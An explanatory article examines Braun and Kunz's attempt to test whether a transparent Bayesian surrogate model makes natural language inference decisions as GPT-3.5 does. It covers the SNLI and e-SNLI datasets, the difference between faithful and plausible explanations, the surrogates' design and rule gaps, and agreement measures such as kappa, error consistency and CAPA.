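# Measuring whether a transparent surrogate model decides as GPT-3.5 does on natural language inference

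## The task, the model and the question

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that researchers build to stand in for another model whose workings they cannot see. If the surrogate behaves enough like the original, its readable steps may explain what the original does. How much they explain depends on what counts as similar behavior and how it is checked. In *A Hypothesis-Driven Framework for the Analysis of Self-Rationalising Models*, Braun and Kunz (2024) compared a surrogate with OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers had already collected human answers and explanations for this task, which makes it convenient for such a comparison.

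### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is labeled *entailment* because anyone who accepts the premise should accept it too. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is labeled *contradiction* because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is labeled *neutral* because the premise leaves open whether the dogs are puppies and whether there is a stick.

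Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave this example to the crowd workers who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. Each worker read a photograph's caption without seeing the photograph, then wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The captions are the premises and the workers' sentences are the hypotheses. Nearly all the captions came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 fairly literal descriptions of some 30,000 pictures. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs, split almost evenly among the labels.

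In SNLI, both sentences in a pair are about the same unseen photograph, which removes most of the doubt about whether they refer to the same event. Without a shared picture, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they report one sinking, but are neutral if they report two. Using a picture also means that an SNLI label reflects what a reader with ordinary knowledge would conclude about a scene, which is a looser standard than logical proof.

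People do not always agree on the label for a pair. For about a tenth of the pairs, Bowman and colleagues collected four more labels and used the one chosen by at least three of the five people as the "gold" label. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and 2% had no majority. In one pair, the premise describes a smiling woman in costume holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes her as a happy woman in a fairy costume. Three people chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. Agreement was lowest on neutral pairs, so some of the disagreement between any two models will come from the task itself.

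*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human explanations to the same pairs. Annotators saw the premise, the hypothesis and the label, highlighted the words they thought essential, and then wrote a reason that reused at least half of those words. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the premise and walks away empty-handed in the hypothesis, and the explanation is that holding a stick takes hands. Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation or test pair has three. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was about twice that for entailment, where annotators often gave one reason when the pair needed several. Because the annotators already knew the label when they wrote, their explanations justify an answer but don't record how anyone reached it.

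Explanations are much harder to guess than labels. Camburu and colleagues trained a network on the hypothesis alone, without the premise, and it got 66 of 100 test labels right. A second network with the same input produced correct explanations for about 7 of those 100 pairs. The labels can be guessed because the crowd workers used certain words mostly with one label, such as "sleeping" in contradictions and "outdoors" in entailments. A model can learn these patterns and score well without comparing the two sentences.

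### GPT-3.5 and its retirement

OpenAI used the name GPT-3.5 for several models. Braun and Kunz studied text-davinci-003, and "GPT-3.5" means that version here unless another is named. OpenAI had tuned it with human feedback, training it to produce outputs people prefer. Braun and Kunz note that it may also differ in other ways from the model OpenAI had described in print.

Braun and Kunz gave GPT-3.5 a prompt that began with an instruction to classify a premise and hypothesis pair and justify the decision. Six worked examples followed, two for each label, each with a premise, a hypothesis, a label and an explanation. The prompt ended with a new premise and hypothesis, and the model continued the pattern by writing a label and then an explanation. An explanation that a language model writes for its own answer is called a self-explanation. Because a language model generates text from left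 to right, GPT-3.5 had already written the label when it began the explanation, so writing the explanation cannot have helped produce the label.

OpenAI never published GPT-3.5's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns one text into another. Outsiders could send it text and read its output, but they could not inspect the computation in between, so an explanation of GPT-3.5 had to rely on a surrogate model.

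Even that access has ended. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced in July 2023 that text-davinci-003 would shut down on 4 January 2024, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists it among past shutdowns under that date. Customers who had already set up the model on Microsoft's Azure cloud had until 14 June 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. OpenAI recommended replacing it with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a different model that was "trained similarly", and scheduled that model's shutdown for 28 September 2026. The chat version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, followed on 23 October, according to *OpenAI API models* on the independent tracker endoflife.date. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included any GPT-3.5 model. OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity for a model past its shutdown date, by arrangement with its sales team,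 but researchers attempting a replication can hardly count on getting it.

Nobody can now repeat the experiments on the original model, at least through OpenAI's standard service, as Braun and Kunz had warned might happen. Their code is public, so anyone can rebuild the surrogates and compare them with any GPT-3.5 outputs that survive, but no one can alter a premise and see whether text-davinci-003 changes its label. Running the same procedure on a current model would be a useful test of the method, but it would provide little evidence about whether the original finding was right.

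### What "similar" can mean

The most familiar surrogates come from LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. LIME trains a simple, interpretable model on the black-box model's own predictions and uses it to highlight the parts of the input that mattered. Braun and Kunz instead start with a guess about how GPT-3.5 solves the whole task and turn it into a Bayesian network, a model that shows which judgements depend on which others.

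If such a surrogate and GPT-3.5 both label the couch sentence a contradiction, they agree on that input. The surrogate's *fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the two agree. Fidelity is easy to measure, and it is the weakest sense of "similar".

Suppose we change the premise so that the two dogs are sitting on a sofa. If both models switch to entailment, they respond alike to the change, which is a stronger claim than that they agree on the original pair. For example, the network that receives only hypotheses might well also have labelled the original pair a contradiction, but it cannot switch, because its input has not changed.

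The strongest claim is that the two models share a *decision process*, the steps and intermediate judgements that lead from input to answer. For example, both might compare "running through a field" with "sitting on a couch", judge them incompatible, and derive the label from that judgement. An explanation of GPT-3.5 depends on this claim, but nobody could check it directly because the model's weights are hidden.

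Two systems can give the same answers through different processes. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), which compares the mistakes of people and image-recognition networks, illustrates this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures for putting a list in order. Quicksort picks one item, divides the rest into smaller and larger, and then does the same within each group. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. On the list 5, 2, 8, 1, a Quicksort that always picks the first item compares 5 with 2, 8 and 1, then 2 with 1. Mergesort compares 5 with 2 and 8 with 1, then merges the sorted pairs by comparing 2 with 1, 2 with 8 and 5 with 8. Both return 1, 2, 5, 8, but only Mergesort compares 8 with 1, so an explanation of the result that mentions this comparison would be false for Quicksort.

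The two procedures agree on every list of numbers, including any list made by altering another, so changing the inputs would not tell them apart either if we could see only the sorted list. Changing the inputs is still worthwhile for language models, because a real comparison covers only a sample of inputs, and two models that agree on the SNLI sample may well disagree on altered sentences. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that similar output is necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy, so a mismatch counts against a shared strategy but a match does not establish one.

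Much of the research on explanations has nevertheless relied on this inference. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, surveyed how researchers evaluate explanations of language-processing models and identified the underlying assumptions. One, which they call the Model Assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Fidelity scores depend on this assumption, which implies that a surrogate is not a faithful account of a model if their decisions differ. The sorting example is consistent with that implication, but it refutes the converse claim that two models making the same predictions must reason the same way. Another, the Prediction Assumption, is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this assumption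 is more useful for disproving an explanation than for proving it, since a proof might require checking the entire input space.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities of an explanation that are easy to confuse: *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, and *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

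An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as a pair from SNLI shows. The premise describes a man inspecting a uniform, and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". Suppose a model answers "contradiction" and explains that a man cannot inspect a uniform in his sleep. This explanation is true, relevant and plausible, but it is faithful only if that incompatibility influenced the label. A model that had learned to answer "contradiction" whenever "sleeping" appears could produce the same label and explanation. The explanation would then be unfaithful, but a reader could not tell this from its wording.

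For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness. People can judge whether an explanation sounds right, but to tell whether it matched the model's reasoning they would already have to understand the model, and then they would not need the explanation. Usefulness is not a good test either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, because they would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, even though the highlighted words played no part in its answers. The harm comes when people mistake a convincing or useful explanation for a faithful one, as when a judge reads a convincing explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's actual grounds.

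They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a critic who looks for inputs on which the two diverge will find some. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which task and on which inputs. A surrogate needs this graded standard more than most explanations do, since a network simple enough to read will not reproduce everything a large language model does.

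GPT-3.5's stated reason may persuade without being faithful, and so may a surrogate network with labelled parts. Braun and Kunz wrote down a hypothesis about how GPT-3.5 performs NLI, built a surrogate that carries it out, and tested whether the surrogate decides as GPT-3.5 does. They compared the labels and explanations from two versions of the surrogate with GPT-3.5's, and found that neither version was strongly similar to GPT-3.5.

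## Building a surrogate from a stated hypothesis

Braun and Kunz began with a hypothetical global explanation (HGE), their term for a written guess about how GPT-3.5 solves the whole task. According to this guess, GPT-3.5 "compares pairs of subphrases", one from the premise and one from the hypothesis, and classifies each pair as contradiction, entailment or neutral. It then applies "deterministic rules", which always give the same final label for the same classifications. In the example of the two dogs, the contradiction between "running through a field" and "sitting on a couch" would decide the label.

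Braun and Kunz presented the work at a student research workshop in March 2024. They describe the HGE as oversimplified and use it to demonstrate a method. They hope later versions will refine the hypothesis, so that researchers can measure how much more of the language model's behavior each refinement covers.

The HGE is stated in one English sentence, so turning it into a program to test it requires choosing what counts as a subphrase, which pairs to compare and what the rules are. Braun and Kunz made these choices in a Bayesian network they call a statistical surrogate model (SSM). They built a large version and a small one, which compare different pairs.

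### From sentences to phrases

The SSMs use five types of phrase: subject, verb, object, location, and the subject's clothing. Braun and Kunz picked these after looking through the training data. They probably included clothing because SNLI's premises are photo captions, which often mention what people are wearing. They acknowledge that the list is incomplete, and say that more types would cover more of the data but make the network more complex.

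Braun and Kunz found the phrases with spaCy, a software library whose parser identifies how the words in a sentence depend on each other, for example that "dogs" is the subject of "running". The network has only one slot each for subject, verb and object, so they discarded sentences with more than one of any of these. That left about 175,000 of some 570,000 pairs, or 30.8% of the original dataset.

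The filter leaves out more than two thirds of the task, which limits what we can conclude about GPT-3.5 from the comparison. It probably also favors the HGE, because it removes sentences like "A man sings while a woman plays the guitar". A reader of that sentence has to keep track of who is doing what, and comparing isolated phrases would lose this. The low similarity that Braun and Kunz found therefore comes from sentences that should have suited their hypothesis.

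Braun and Kunz then turned each phrase into a vector by adding up the spaCy vectors of its words. Each word's vector has 300 numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. If a sentence mentioned several locations or several items of clothing, they added those together too. Addition ignores order, so "a red shirt and blue trousers" gets the same vector as "a blue shirt and red trousers". Each SSM receives only ten vectors as input, five from the premise and five from the hypothesis.

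### Pairs, rules and probabilities

In a Bayesian network diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. In the SSMs, arrows run from the phrases to a layer of hidden variables, and from these to the final label. Each hidden variable represents the relation between one premise phrase and one hypothesis phrase, and its value is contradiction, entailment or neutral. These variables are hidden because the dataset contains labels only for whole sentence pairs.

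The large SSM compares every premise phrase with every hypothesis phrase, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 hidden variables. The small SSM leaves out the six that cross subject, verb and object, such as the premise's subject with the hypothesis's object, because Braun and Kunz expected those pairs to usually be neutral. The remaining 19 are the three that compare subject with subject, verb with verb and object with object, plus all 16 pairs that involve a location or clothing phrase. Some of those cross-type pairs are useful, since being on a treadmill is evidence of what a person is doing. Others, such as the premise's clothing with the hypothesis's location, seem no more informative than the six left out.

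Three rules turn the hidden values into a label:

- **Contradiction:** at least one pair has the value contradiction.
- **Entailment:** for every hypothesis phrase, at least one premise phrase entails it.
- **Neutral:** neither of the other conditions holds.

The entailment rule correctly treats the premise and the hypothesis differently. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "Two dogs are running" even though the premise contains an extra phrase. If the sentences are swapped, no premise phrase supports "through a field", so the label is neutral.

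The SSM is uncertain about each pair, so it works with probabilities. Let X be the ten phrases, Y the label, and Z one complete assignment of values to the hidden variables. The probability of a label is then

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | Z) · P(Z | X),

where the sum runs over every possible Z. The first factor, P(Y | Z), is always 1 or 0 because the rules are deterministic. The second, P(Z | X), is the product of the probabilities for the individual pairs, because the network treats them as independent once the phrases are known. The formula therefore adds up the probabilities of all the assignments that lead to a given label.

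The large SSM has about 847 billion (3²⁵) such assignments, and the small one has 1.2 billion. Because the pairs are independent, we don't need to list them all. For instance, the chance of at least one contradiction is 1 minus the chance that no pair contradicts. If the large SSM gives one pair a 90% chance of contradiction and each of the other 24 pairs a 1% chance, the probability of the contradiction label is 1 − 0.1 × 0.99²⁴, or about 92%.

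### Learning about phrases from sentence labels

A small neural network takes the two phrase vectors for each pair and outputs the probabilities of contradiction, entailment and neutral. The large SSM contains 25 of these networks and the small SSM contains 19.

Training a network normally requires correct answers, and nobody had labeled the phrase pairs. Braun and Kunz got around this with expectation-maximization, a standard method that alternates between guessing the hidden values and refitting the model to the guesses. It works as follows:

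1. For each sentence pair in the training data, draw a random value for every hidden variable, using the probabilities that the networks currently give.
2. Apply the rules to these values. If the resulting label differs from the training label, reject the draw and try again until one fits.
3. Train each network on the accepted values as if they were correct answers.
4. Return to the first step with the updated networks.

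Rejection works here because of Bayes' rule. The method needs hidden values Z that are probable given both the phrases X and the label Y, and P(Z | X, Y) is proportional to P(Y | Z) · P(Z | X). Values drawn from the current networks already follow P(Z | X). P(Y | Z) is either 1 or 0, so multiplying by it means keeping the draws that fit the label and discarding the rest.

Suppose a training example labeled contradiction has a premise that puts a woman on the grass and a hypothesis that puts her on a couch. An early draw might treat "woman" and "woman" as a contradiction and "grass" and "couch" as neutral. That draw would satisfy the rules, because one contradiction is enough. But "woman" also appears in both sentences of many entailment and neutral examples, where a draw with a contradiction should fail. Over many examples, the subject network should learn that "woman" does not contradict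 "woman", which leaves the location network to supply the contradiction.

This process rewards only correct sentence labels, so a hidden variable may not end up representing the relation that Braun and Kunz named it after. For example, the network that compares verbs could learn the "sleeping" shortcut and output contradiction whenever the hypothesis verb is "sleeping", whatever the premise verb is. Each small network receives a complete hypothesis phrase, and nothing forces it to use the premise phrase as well, so Braun and Kunz's claim that their Bayesian network by design cannot pick up such cues seems too strong. If the verb network did learn the shortcut, the SSM could still produce the explanation that "inspects" is not the same as "sleeping", which would be plausible but unfaithful to the surrogate itself.

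### Whose labels the surrogates learned

Braun and Kunz don't say outright whether the network's training labels came from people or from GPT-3.5, but human labels are much more likely. They introduce e-SNLI and its labels before they describe the network, and they generate GPT-3.5's labels only after building the SSMs, to compare the SSMs with GPT-3.5. In her doctoral thesis, *Understanding Large Language Models*, Kunz (2024) writes that the Bayesian network's performance was too low for it to reach a high similarity to GPT-3.5. That fits a network that learned the task from human labels and did not perform it very well.

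An SSM that learned from human labels is trained to label sentences correctly while following the HGE, so if it agrees with GPT-3.5, the two reached the same answer independently. An SSM that learned from GPT-3.5's labels would imitate GPT-3.5, as LIME's surrogates imitate the models they explain. The two SSMs would differ most where GPT-3.5 disagrees with the human majority. For example, most people chose neutral for the woman in the fairy costume. If GPT-3.5 chose entailment, training on human labels would push the SSM toward neutral, while training on GPT-3.5's labels would push it toward entailment.

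If a network trained on GPT-3.5's own answers still cannot reproduce them, its structure probably cannot express whatever GPT-3.5 is doing. A poor match tells us less about an independent solver, one not trained to agree with GPT-3.5, because it might simply be bad at NLI. A good match is more informative for the independent solver because agreement was not its training goal, though two competent solvers will often agree because both are right.

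Braun and Kunz got a poor match from what was probably an independent solver. This combination is harder to interpret because the hypothesis may be wrong or the solver may be weak. Training the same networks on GPT-3.5's labels would have helped to separate these explanations. Anyone who still has enough of those labels could run that experiment now, even though GPT-3.5 is no longer available.

### From hidden values to explanations

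The SSM generates an explanation for its label by inserting phrases into a template. The template depends on the label and on whether the two phrases are the same type. In the table, A is a premise phrase, B is a hypothesis phrase, and location and verb are an example of two different types.

| Label | Phrase types | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Same | A is not the same as B |
| Contradiction | Different | If the location of sentence 1 is A, then the verb of sentence 2 cannot be B |
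| Entailment | Same | A is the same as B |
| Entailment | Different | If the location of sentence 1 is A, then the verb of sentence 2 has to be B |
| Neutral | Any | There is no indication that the verb of sentence 2 is B |

In one of Braun and Kunz's examples, the premise describes a young woman sitting on the grass among a crowd of dogs. The hypothesis is "The woman is on the couch with the dogs." The location phrases are "grass" and "couch", and the network for that pair classifies them as a contradiction. One contradiction is enough, so the overall label is contradiction. Because both phrases are locations, the first template applies, and both SSMs produce "Grass is not the same as couch", a reason a person might well give too.

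The template fits this example better than it fits many others. "Not the same" is weaker than contradiction, since "dog" is not the same as "animal" but the two don't contradict each other. "The same" is stronger than entailment, so an SSM that correctly classifies "dogs" as entailing "animals" would output the explanation that dogs are the same as animals. Some of the false explanations will therefore come from the templates, even where the networks classified the phrases correctly.

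A second example goes wrong earlier. The premise is "A man tries to get himself into shape on a treadmill", and the hypothesis is "A man exercising". The small SSM correctly labels the pair entailment and gives three reasons. The first is that "man" is the same as "a man", which is true but trivial. The second is that "get is the same as exercising", which is false. The SSM reduced "tries to get himself into shape" to "get" and lost the words that connect it to exercise. The third is that if the location is a treadmill, the verb has to be "exercising". This is overstated, since a person can stand still on a treadmill, but it is the only reason of the three that helps support the label.

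The large SSM labels the same pair neutral. Its explanation is that nothing indicates that the hypothesis's subject is a man or that its verb is "exercising". The premise's subject is a man, so the large SSM failed on the easiest comparison in the example.

Training may have allowed this. In the large SSM, any of the five premise phrases can entail the hypothesis's subject, so an accepted draw for an entailment example can mark the premise's verb or object as entailing it and leave the subject pair neutral. In the small SSM, only the premise's subject, location and clothing can entail it. Braun and Kunz similarly suggest that the large SSM may have relied on misleading cues from its less relevant connections. They also note that they used no regularization, which discourages a network from fitting accidental patterns in its training data.

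In a third example, the premise is that two men are shopping for orange juice, and the hypothesis is that they are getting breakfast. Both SSMs predict neutral, but the small one finds no support for the verb "getting" and the large one finds no support for the object "breakfast". Comparing only the labels would miss this difference between two surrogates built from the same HGE.

### Gaps in the rules

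The printed rules can give the same example two labels. Suppose the premise and the hypothesis are both "A man in a coat is walking a dog in a park." Every hypothesis phrase has an identical premise phrase that entails it, so the entailment rule applies. The large SSM also compares the premise's subject, "man", with the hypothesis's object, "dog". If it classifies them as a contradiction, the contradiction rule applies too. The small SSM doesn't make that comparison, but it does compare "coat" with "park", which could also lead to two labels.

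In this case, Braun and Kunz's formula gives each of the two labels a probability of 1, which is impossible because probabilities must sum to 1. A working program has to give one label priority. Braun and Kunz do not specify an order, but putting contradiction first is the natural reading because they state that rule first and without exceptions.

The order of the rules affects training as well as prediction. Suppose the large SSM's networks start by giving each of the three values an equal chance. If the contradiction rule comes first, a draw fits an entailment example only when no pair contradicts and every hypothesis phrase has support, which happens about once in 30,000 draws. If the program instead accepts any draw that satisfies the entailment rule, about half of all draws pass. Nearly all of the accepted draws contain contradictions, and the networks would learn from them as if they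 were correct.

A second gap is how the program handles phrases that a sentence lacks. "A man exercising" has no object, location or clothing, but the entailment rule requires support for all five hypothesis phrases. The small SSM labeled that example entailment anyway, so the program must either treat the empty slots as supported or skip them, but Braun and Kunz do not explain which. If the program feeds empty slots to the networks as vectors, a network could learn to treat a missing phrase as a contradiction.

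The contradiction rule also becomes less reliable as the number of comparisons grows, because one false contradiction among 25 pairs is enough to change the label. If every pair has the same chance of being classified as a contradiction, that chance must stay below about 2.7% in the large SSM and about 3.6% in the small one to keep the overall probability of contradiction under one half. At 5% per pair, the overall probability is 72% in the large SSM and 62% in the small one.

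If each pair has a 5% chance of contradicting, the explanation can also fail to match the label. Contradiction would be the most probable label overall, even though each individual pair would probably not contradict. Braun and Kunz do not say how they choose the hidden values that go into the templates. If they take the most probable value for each pair, the explanation would not include any contradiction.

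Training counteracts these false alarms because neutral examples penalize every contradiction. But Braun and Kunz's scores imply that the large SSM answered contradiction only a little more than a third as often as GPT-3.5 did. Lowering the rate for all 25 pairs may have made the networks miss real contradictions, though other faults could have produced the same result.

An earlier model with similar components avoids most of these problems. In *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also trained a model to classify pairs of phrases using only sentence labels. They wanted to build an explainable NLI model, not to imitate another model.

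Their model matches each phrase with at most one phrase in the other sentence, and only when each is the other's closest counterpart. It would normally pair "man" with "man", so it would not compare "man" with "dog". The model predicts entailment only if every pair is an entailment, so a contradiction in any pair rules it out. It pairs a phrase that has no counterpart with a special empty token. Such a pair can count toward entailment or neutral but not contradiction, because missing information cannot contradict anything. The model also represents each phrase by itself and in the context of its sentence, which might have helped with "get".

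Wu and colleagues also combine the probabilities differently. Their contradiction score is the highest among the matched pairs, so twenty-five pairs at 5% would give a score of 5%, whereas the large SSM gives 72%. For entailment, they first considered multiplying the probabilities of all the pairs, but found that the product was too small next to the other two scores and made training difficult, so they used the geometric mean. With five pairs at 80% each, multiplication gives 33% and the geometric mean gives 80%. The SSMs have a similar problem, because every hypothesis phrase needs support and the chances multiply.

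Wu and colleagues' design fits the wording of the HGE as well as either SSM does, since it compares phrases in pairs, classifies each pair and applies fixed rules. Braun and Kunz accept that their hypothesis allows many surrogates, and that a full test would mean building every viable one and comparing it with GPT-3.5.

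## Comparing the labels

The easiest way to compare a surrogate with GPT-3.5 is to check whether the two give the same labels, ignoring the explanations. Braun and Kunz did this for both SSMs. They also compared the human labels with GPT-3.5's, which shows how closely people who know the task match the model.

### Fidelity, precision and recall

Braun and Kunz report fidelity, the share of pairs that get the same label from both systems, under the name accuracy. They use that name because they treat GPT-3.5's label as the right answer, even where most people chose another. A single proportion hides which labels cause the disagreement, so they also report recall and precision for each label. For contradiction, these are:

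recall = pairs both systems label contradiction / pairs GPT-3.5 labels contradiction

precision = pairs both systems label contradiction / pairs the SSM labels contradiction

An SSM that always answered contradiction would have perfect recall for that label but poor precision. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives Braun and Kunz's results, with GPT-3.5's labels as the reference throughout. The average F1 gives the three labels equal weight.

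| Measure | Large SSM | Small SSM | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.468 | 0.556 | 0.807 |
| Average F1 | 0.449 | 0.545 | 0.788 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.219 | 0.339 | 0.709 |
| Contradiction, precision | 0.763 | 0.713 | 0.949 |
| Contradiction, recall | 0.286 | 0.576 | 0.899 |
| Entailment, precision | 0.619 | 0.667 | 0.968 |
| Entailment, recall | 0.549 | 0.573 | 0.704 |
| Neutral, precision | 0.242 | 0.299 | 0.485 |
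| Neutral, recall | 0.630 | 0.528 | 0.887 |

The large SSM gives the same label as GPT-3.5 on slightly less than half of the pairs, and the small SSM does so on slightly more than half. The human labels match GPT-3.5's on about four fifths. Braun and Kunz don't report how many pairs these figures are based on, so we can't calculate a margin of error.

### Subtracting chance agreement

Two systems that ignored the sentences and answered at random would still agree on some pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

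κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement (the fidelity), and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when two systems agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

The chance level depends on how often each system uses each label. Braun and Kunz don't report those frequencies, but their precision and recall figures determine them. GPT-3.5 answered contradiction for about 36% of the pairs, entailment for 46% and neutral for 17%. The large SSM's shares were about 14%, 41% and 46%. (Neither set adds up to exactly 100% because of rounding.) If the two systems' answers were unrelated, both would choose contradiction for 0.36 × 0.14 of the pairs, and so on for the other labels:

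p_e = 0.36 × 0.14 + 0.46 × 0.41 + 0.17 × 0.46 ≈ 0.32

Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the same result without the frequencies:

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.468 − 0.219) / (1 − 0.219) ≈ 0.32

The same calculation gives 0.33 for the small SSM and 0.34 for the human labels. The large SSM agrees with GPT-3.5 on nearly half of the pairs, which is about 0.15 above chance. The largest possible margin was 0.68, so its agreement is only about a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect match. The figure is a third for the small SSM and about 70% for the human labels.

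The small SSM's printed fidelity of 0.556 is probably a misprint, because its precision, recall and kappa all fit 0.566 better. The higher figure would raise its chance level to 0.34 but would not change the comparison.

Because the three chance levels are close, the correction doesn't change the ranking. It matters more for a surrogate that overuses one label. A program that always answered entailment would match GPT-3.5 on about 46% of the pairs, almost as many as the large SSM does. Its chance level would be the same, so its kappa would be 0, compared with 0.219 for the large SSM.

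### Where the surrogates depart from GPT-3.5

The large SSM labels as contradiction only 0.286 of the pairs that GPT-3.5 gives that label. When it does answer contradiction, GPT-3.5 agrees about three times in four, slightly more often than with the small SSM. It misses most of GPT-3.5's contradictions because it rarely gives that answer and instead labels almost half of all pairs neutral. About two thirds of its disagreements with GPT-3.5 are pairs that it labels neutral and GPT-3.5 does not.

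Neutral is the fallback in the SSM's rules, so we would expect the SSM to overuse it if its networks often fail to recognize how two phrases are related, as the large SSM did with "man" in the treadmill example.

The small SSM's recall on GPT-3.5's contradictions is 0.576, twice that of the comparison model, and this accounts for its whole advantage. When the recalls are weighted by how often GPT-3.5 uses each label, contradiction adds more than ten percentage points of agreement, entailment adds about one, and neutral subtracts about two.

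GPT-3.5 was more likely than most people to conclude that the hypothesis follows, and a good surrogate should reproduce this tendency. People divided these pairs almost evenly among the three labels, but GPT-3.5 answered neutral only about half as often as they did. It agreed with fewer than half of their neutral labels. In at least three fifths of its disagreements with people, they chose neutral and it chose entailment.

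Neither SSM does this. The small SSM answered neutral for about 31% of the pairs, close to the human share of 32%, and the large SSM's share was well above both. We might expect this if the SSMs learned from human labels, as they probably did.

### Whether two systems fail on the same items

Kappa corrects for how often each system uses each label but not for how good each system is at the task, so two competent solvers can get a high kappa because both are usually right. Comparing their mistakes is a better test of whether they decide the same way, since there are many ways to be wrong.

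Geirhos and colleagues developed a measure called error consistency for this purpose. It records only whether each answer is right or wrong, and asks whether two systems are right and wrong on the same items more often than their accuracies predict. For systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the chance level is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The first term is the chance that both are right and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Two independent systems that are each 90% accurate would match on 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 of the items. Error consistency then has the same form as kappa:

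error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong. Suppose each system misses 10 of 100 questions, so both have 90% accuracy. If they have only one miss in common, c_obs is 0.82 and their error consistency is 0. If they have five in common, c_obs is 0.90 and their error consistency is 0.44.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and image-recognition networks. The networks were more consistent with each other than people were with each other, even though the people were more accurate. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the part of the primate brain that recognizes objects, made mistakes much like those of an ordinary image network, although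 other researchers had called it the best current model of that system. A surrogate built from a hypothesis may likewise be designed to resemble its target and still not behave like it.

To compute error consistency for an SSM, we would need its accuracy against the human labels, which Braun and Kunz don't report. Together with GPT-3.5's accuracy of 0.807 against the same labels, it would give the overlap expected by chance. To calculate the observed overlap, we would also need the share of pairs that both systems get right. Anyone who has the human, GPT-3.5 and SSM labels for each pair could work out both missing numbers in minutes.

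### Which wrong answer, and how confidently

Error consistency treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose people label a pair neutral, GPT-3.5 answers entailment and the SSM answers contradiction. Both are wrong, so the measure counts this as a match, although the two answers are opposites.

*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) compares systems' wrong labels using misclassification agreement, which is Cohen's kappa computed only on the items that both systems get wrong. Some pairs of systems had high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, meaning that they misclassified the same images but gave them different wrong labels. This happened mostly with badly distorted images that were hard for both systems.

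Xu and colleagues also compared these scores with measures of internal similarity. Among image and video networks tested on the same kind of data, pairs that made similar errors tended to have similar internal states. This gives some support for studying behavior when the internals are hidden. But those systems were all neural networks trained on visual tasks, and a small Bayesian network and a large language model have much less in common.

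In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure that takes account of both the wrong answers and the models' confidence. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The average of these sums over all questions is the observed agreement.

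Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Their top answers differ, so comparing labels counts this as complete disagreement. Now suppose one model gives 0.99 and 0.01, and the other gives 0.51 and 0.49. Their top answers match, so comparing labels counts this as complete agreement, even though one model is almost certain and the other is nearly undecided. CAPA's observed agreement is about 0.50 in the first case and 0.51 in the second.

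When every question has k options, CAPA's chance level is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The second term assumes that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. The final score again has the form of kappa. Goel and colleagues note that the measure also works without probabilities, by giving the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0.

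In that simpler form, the observed agreement is the fidelity, so the only missing number is the SSM's accuracy *a* against the human labels. With three labels and GPT-3.5's accuracy of 0.807, the chance level is 0.807*a* + 0.193(1 − *a*)/2. For the large SSM, this equals its fidelity of 0.468 when *a* is about 0.52. At that accuracy, the large SSM would agree with GPT-3.5 only as often as we would expect from an unrelated solver of the same accuracy. If it was more accurate, it agreed with GPT-3.5 less often than such a solver would. For the small SSM, the corresponding accuracy is about 0.65.

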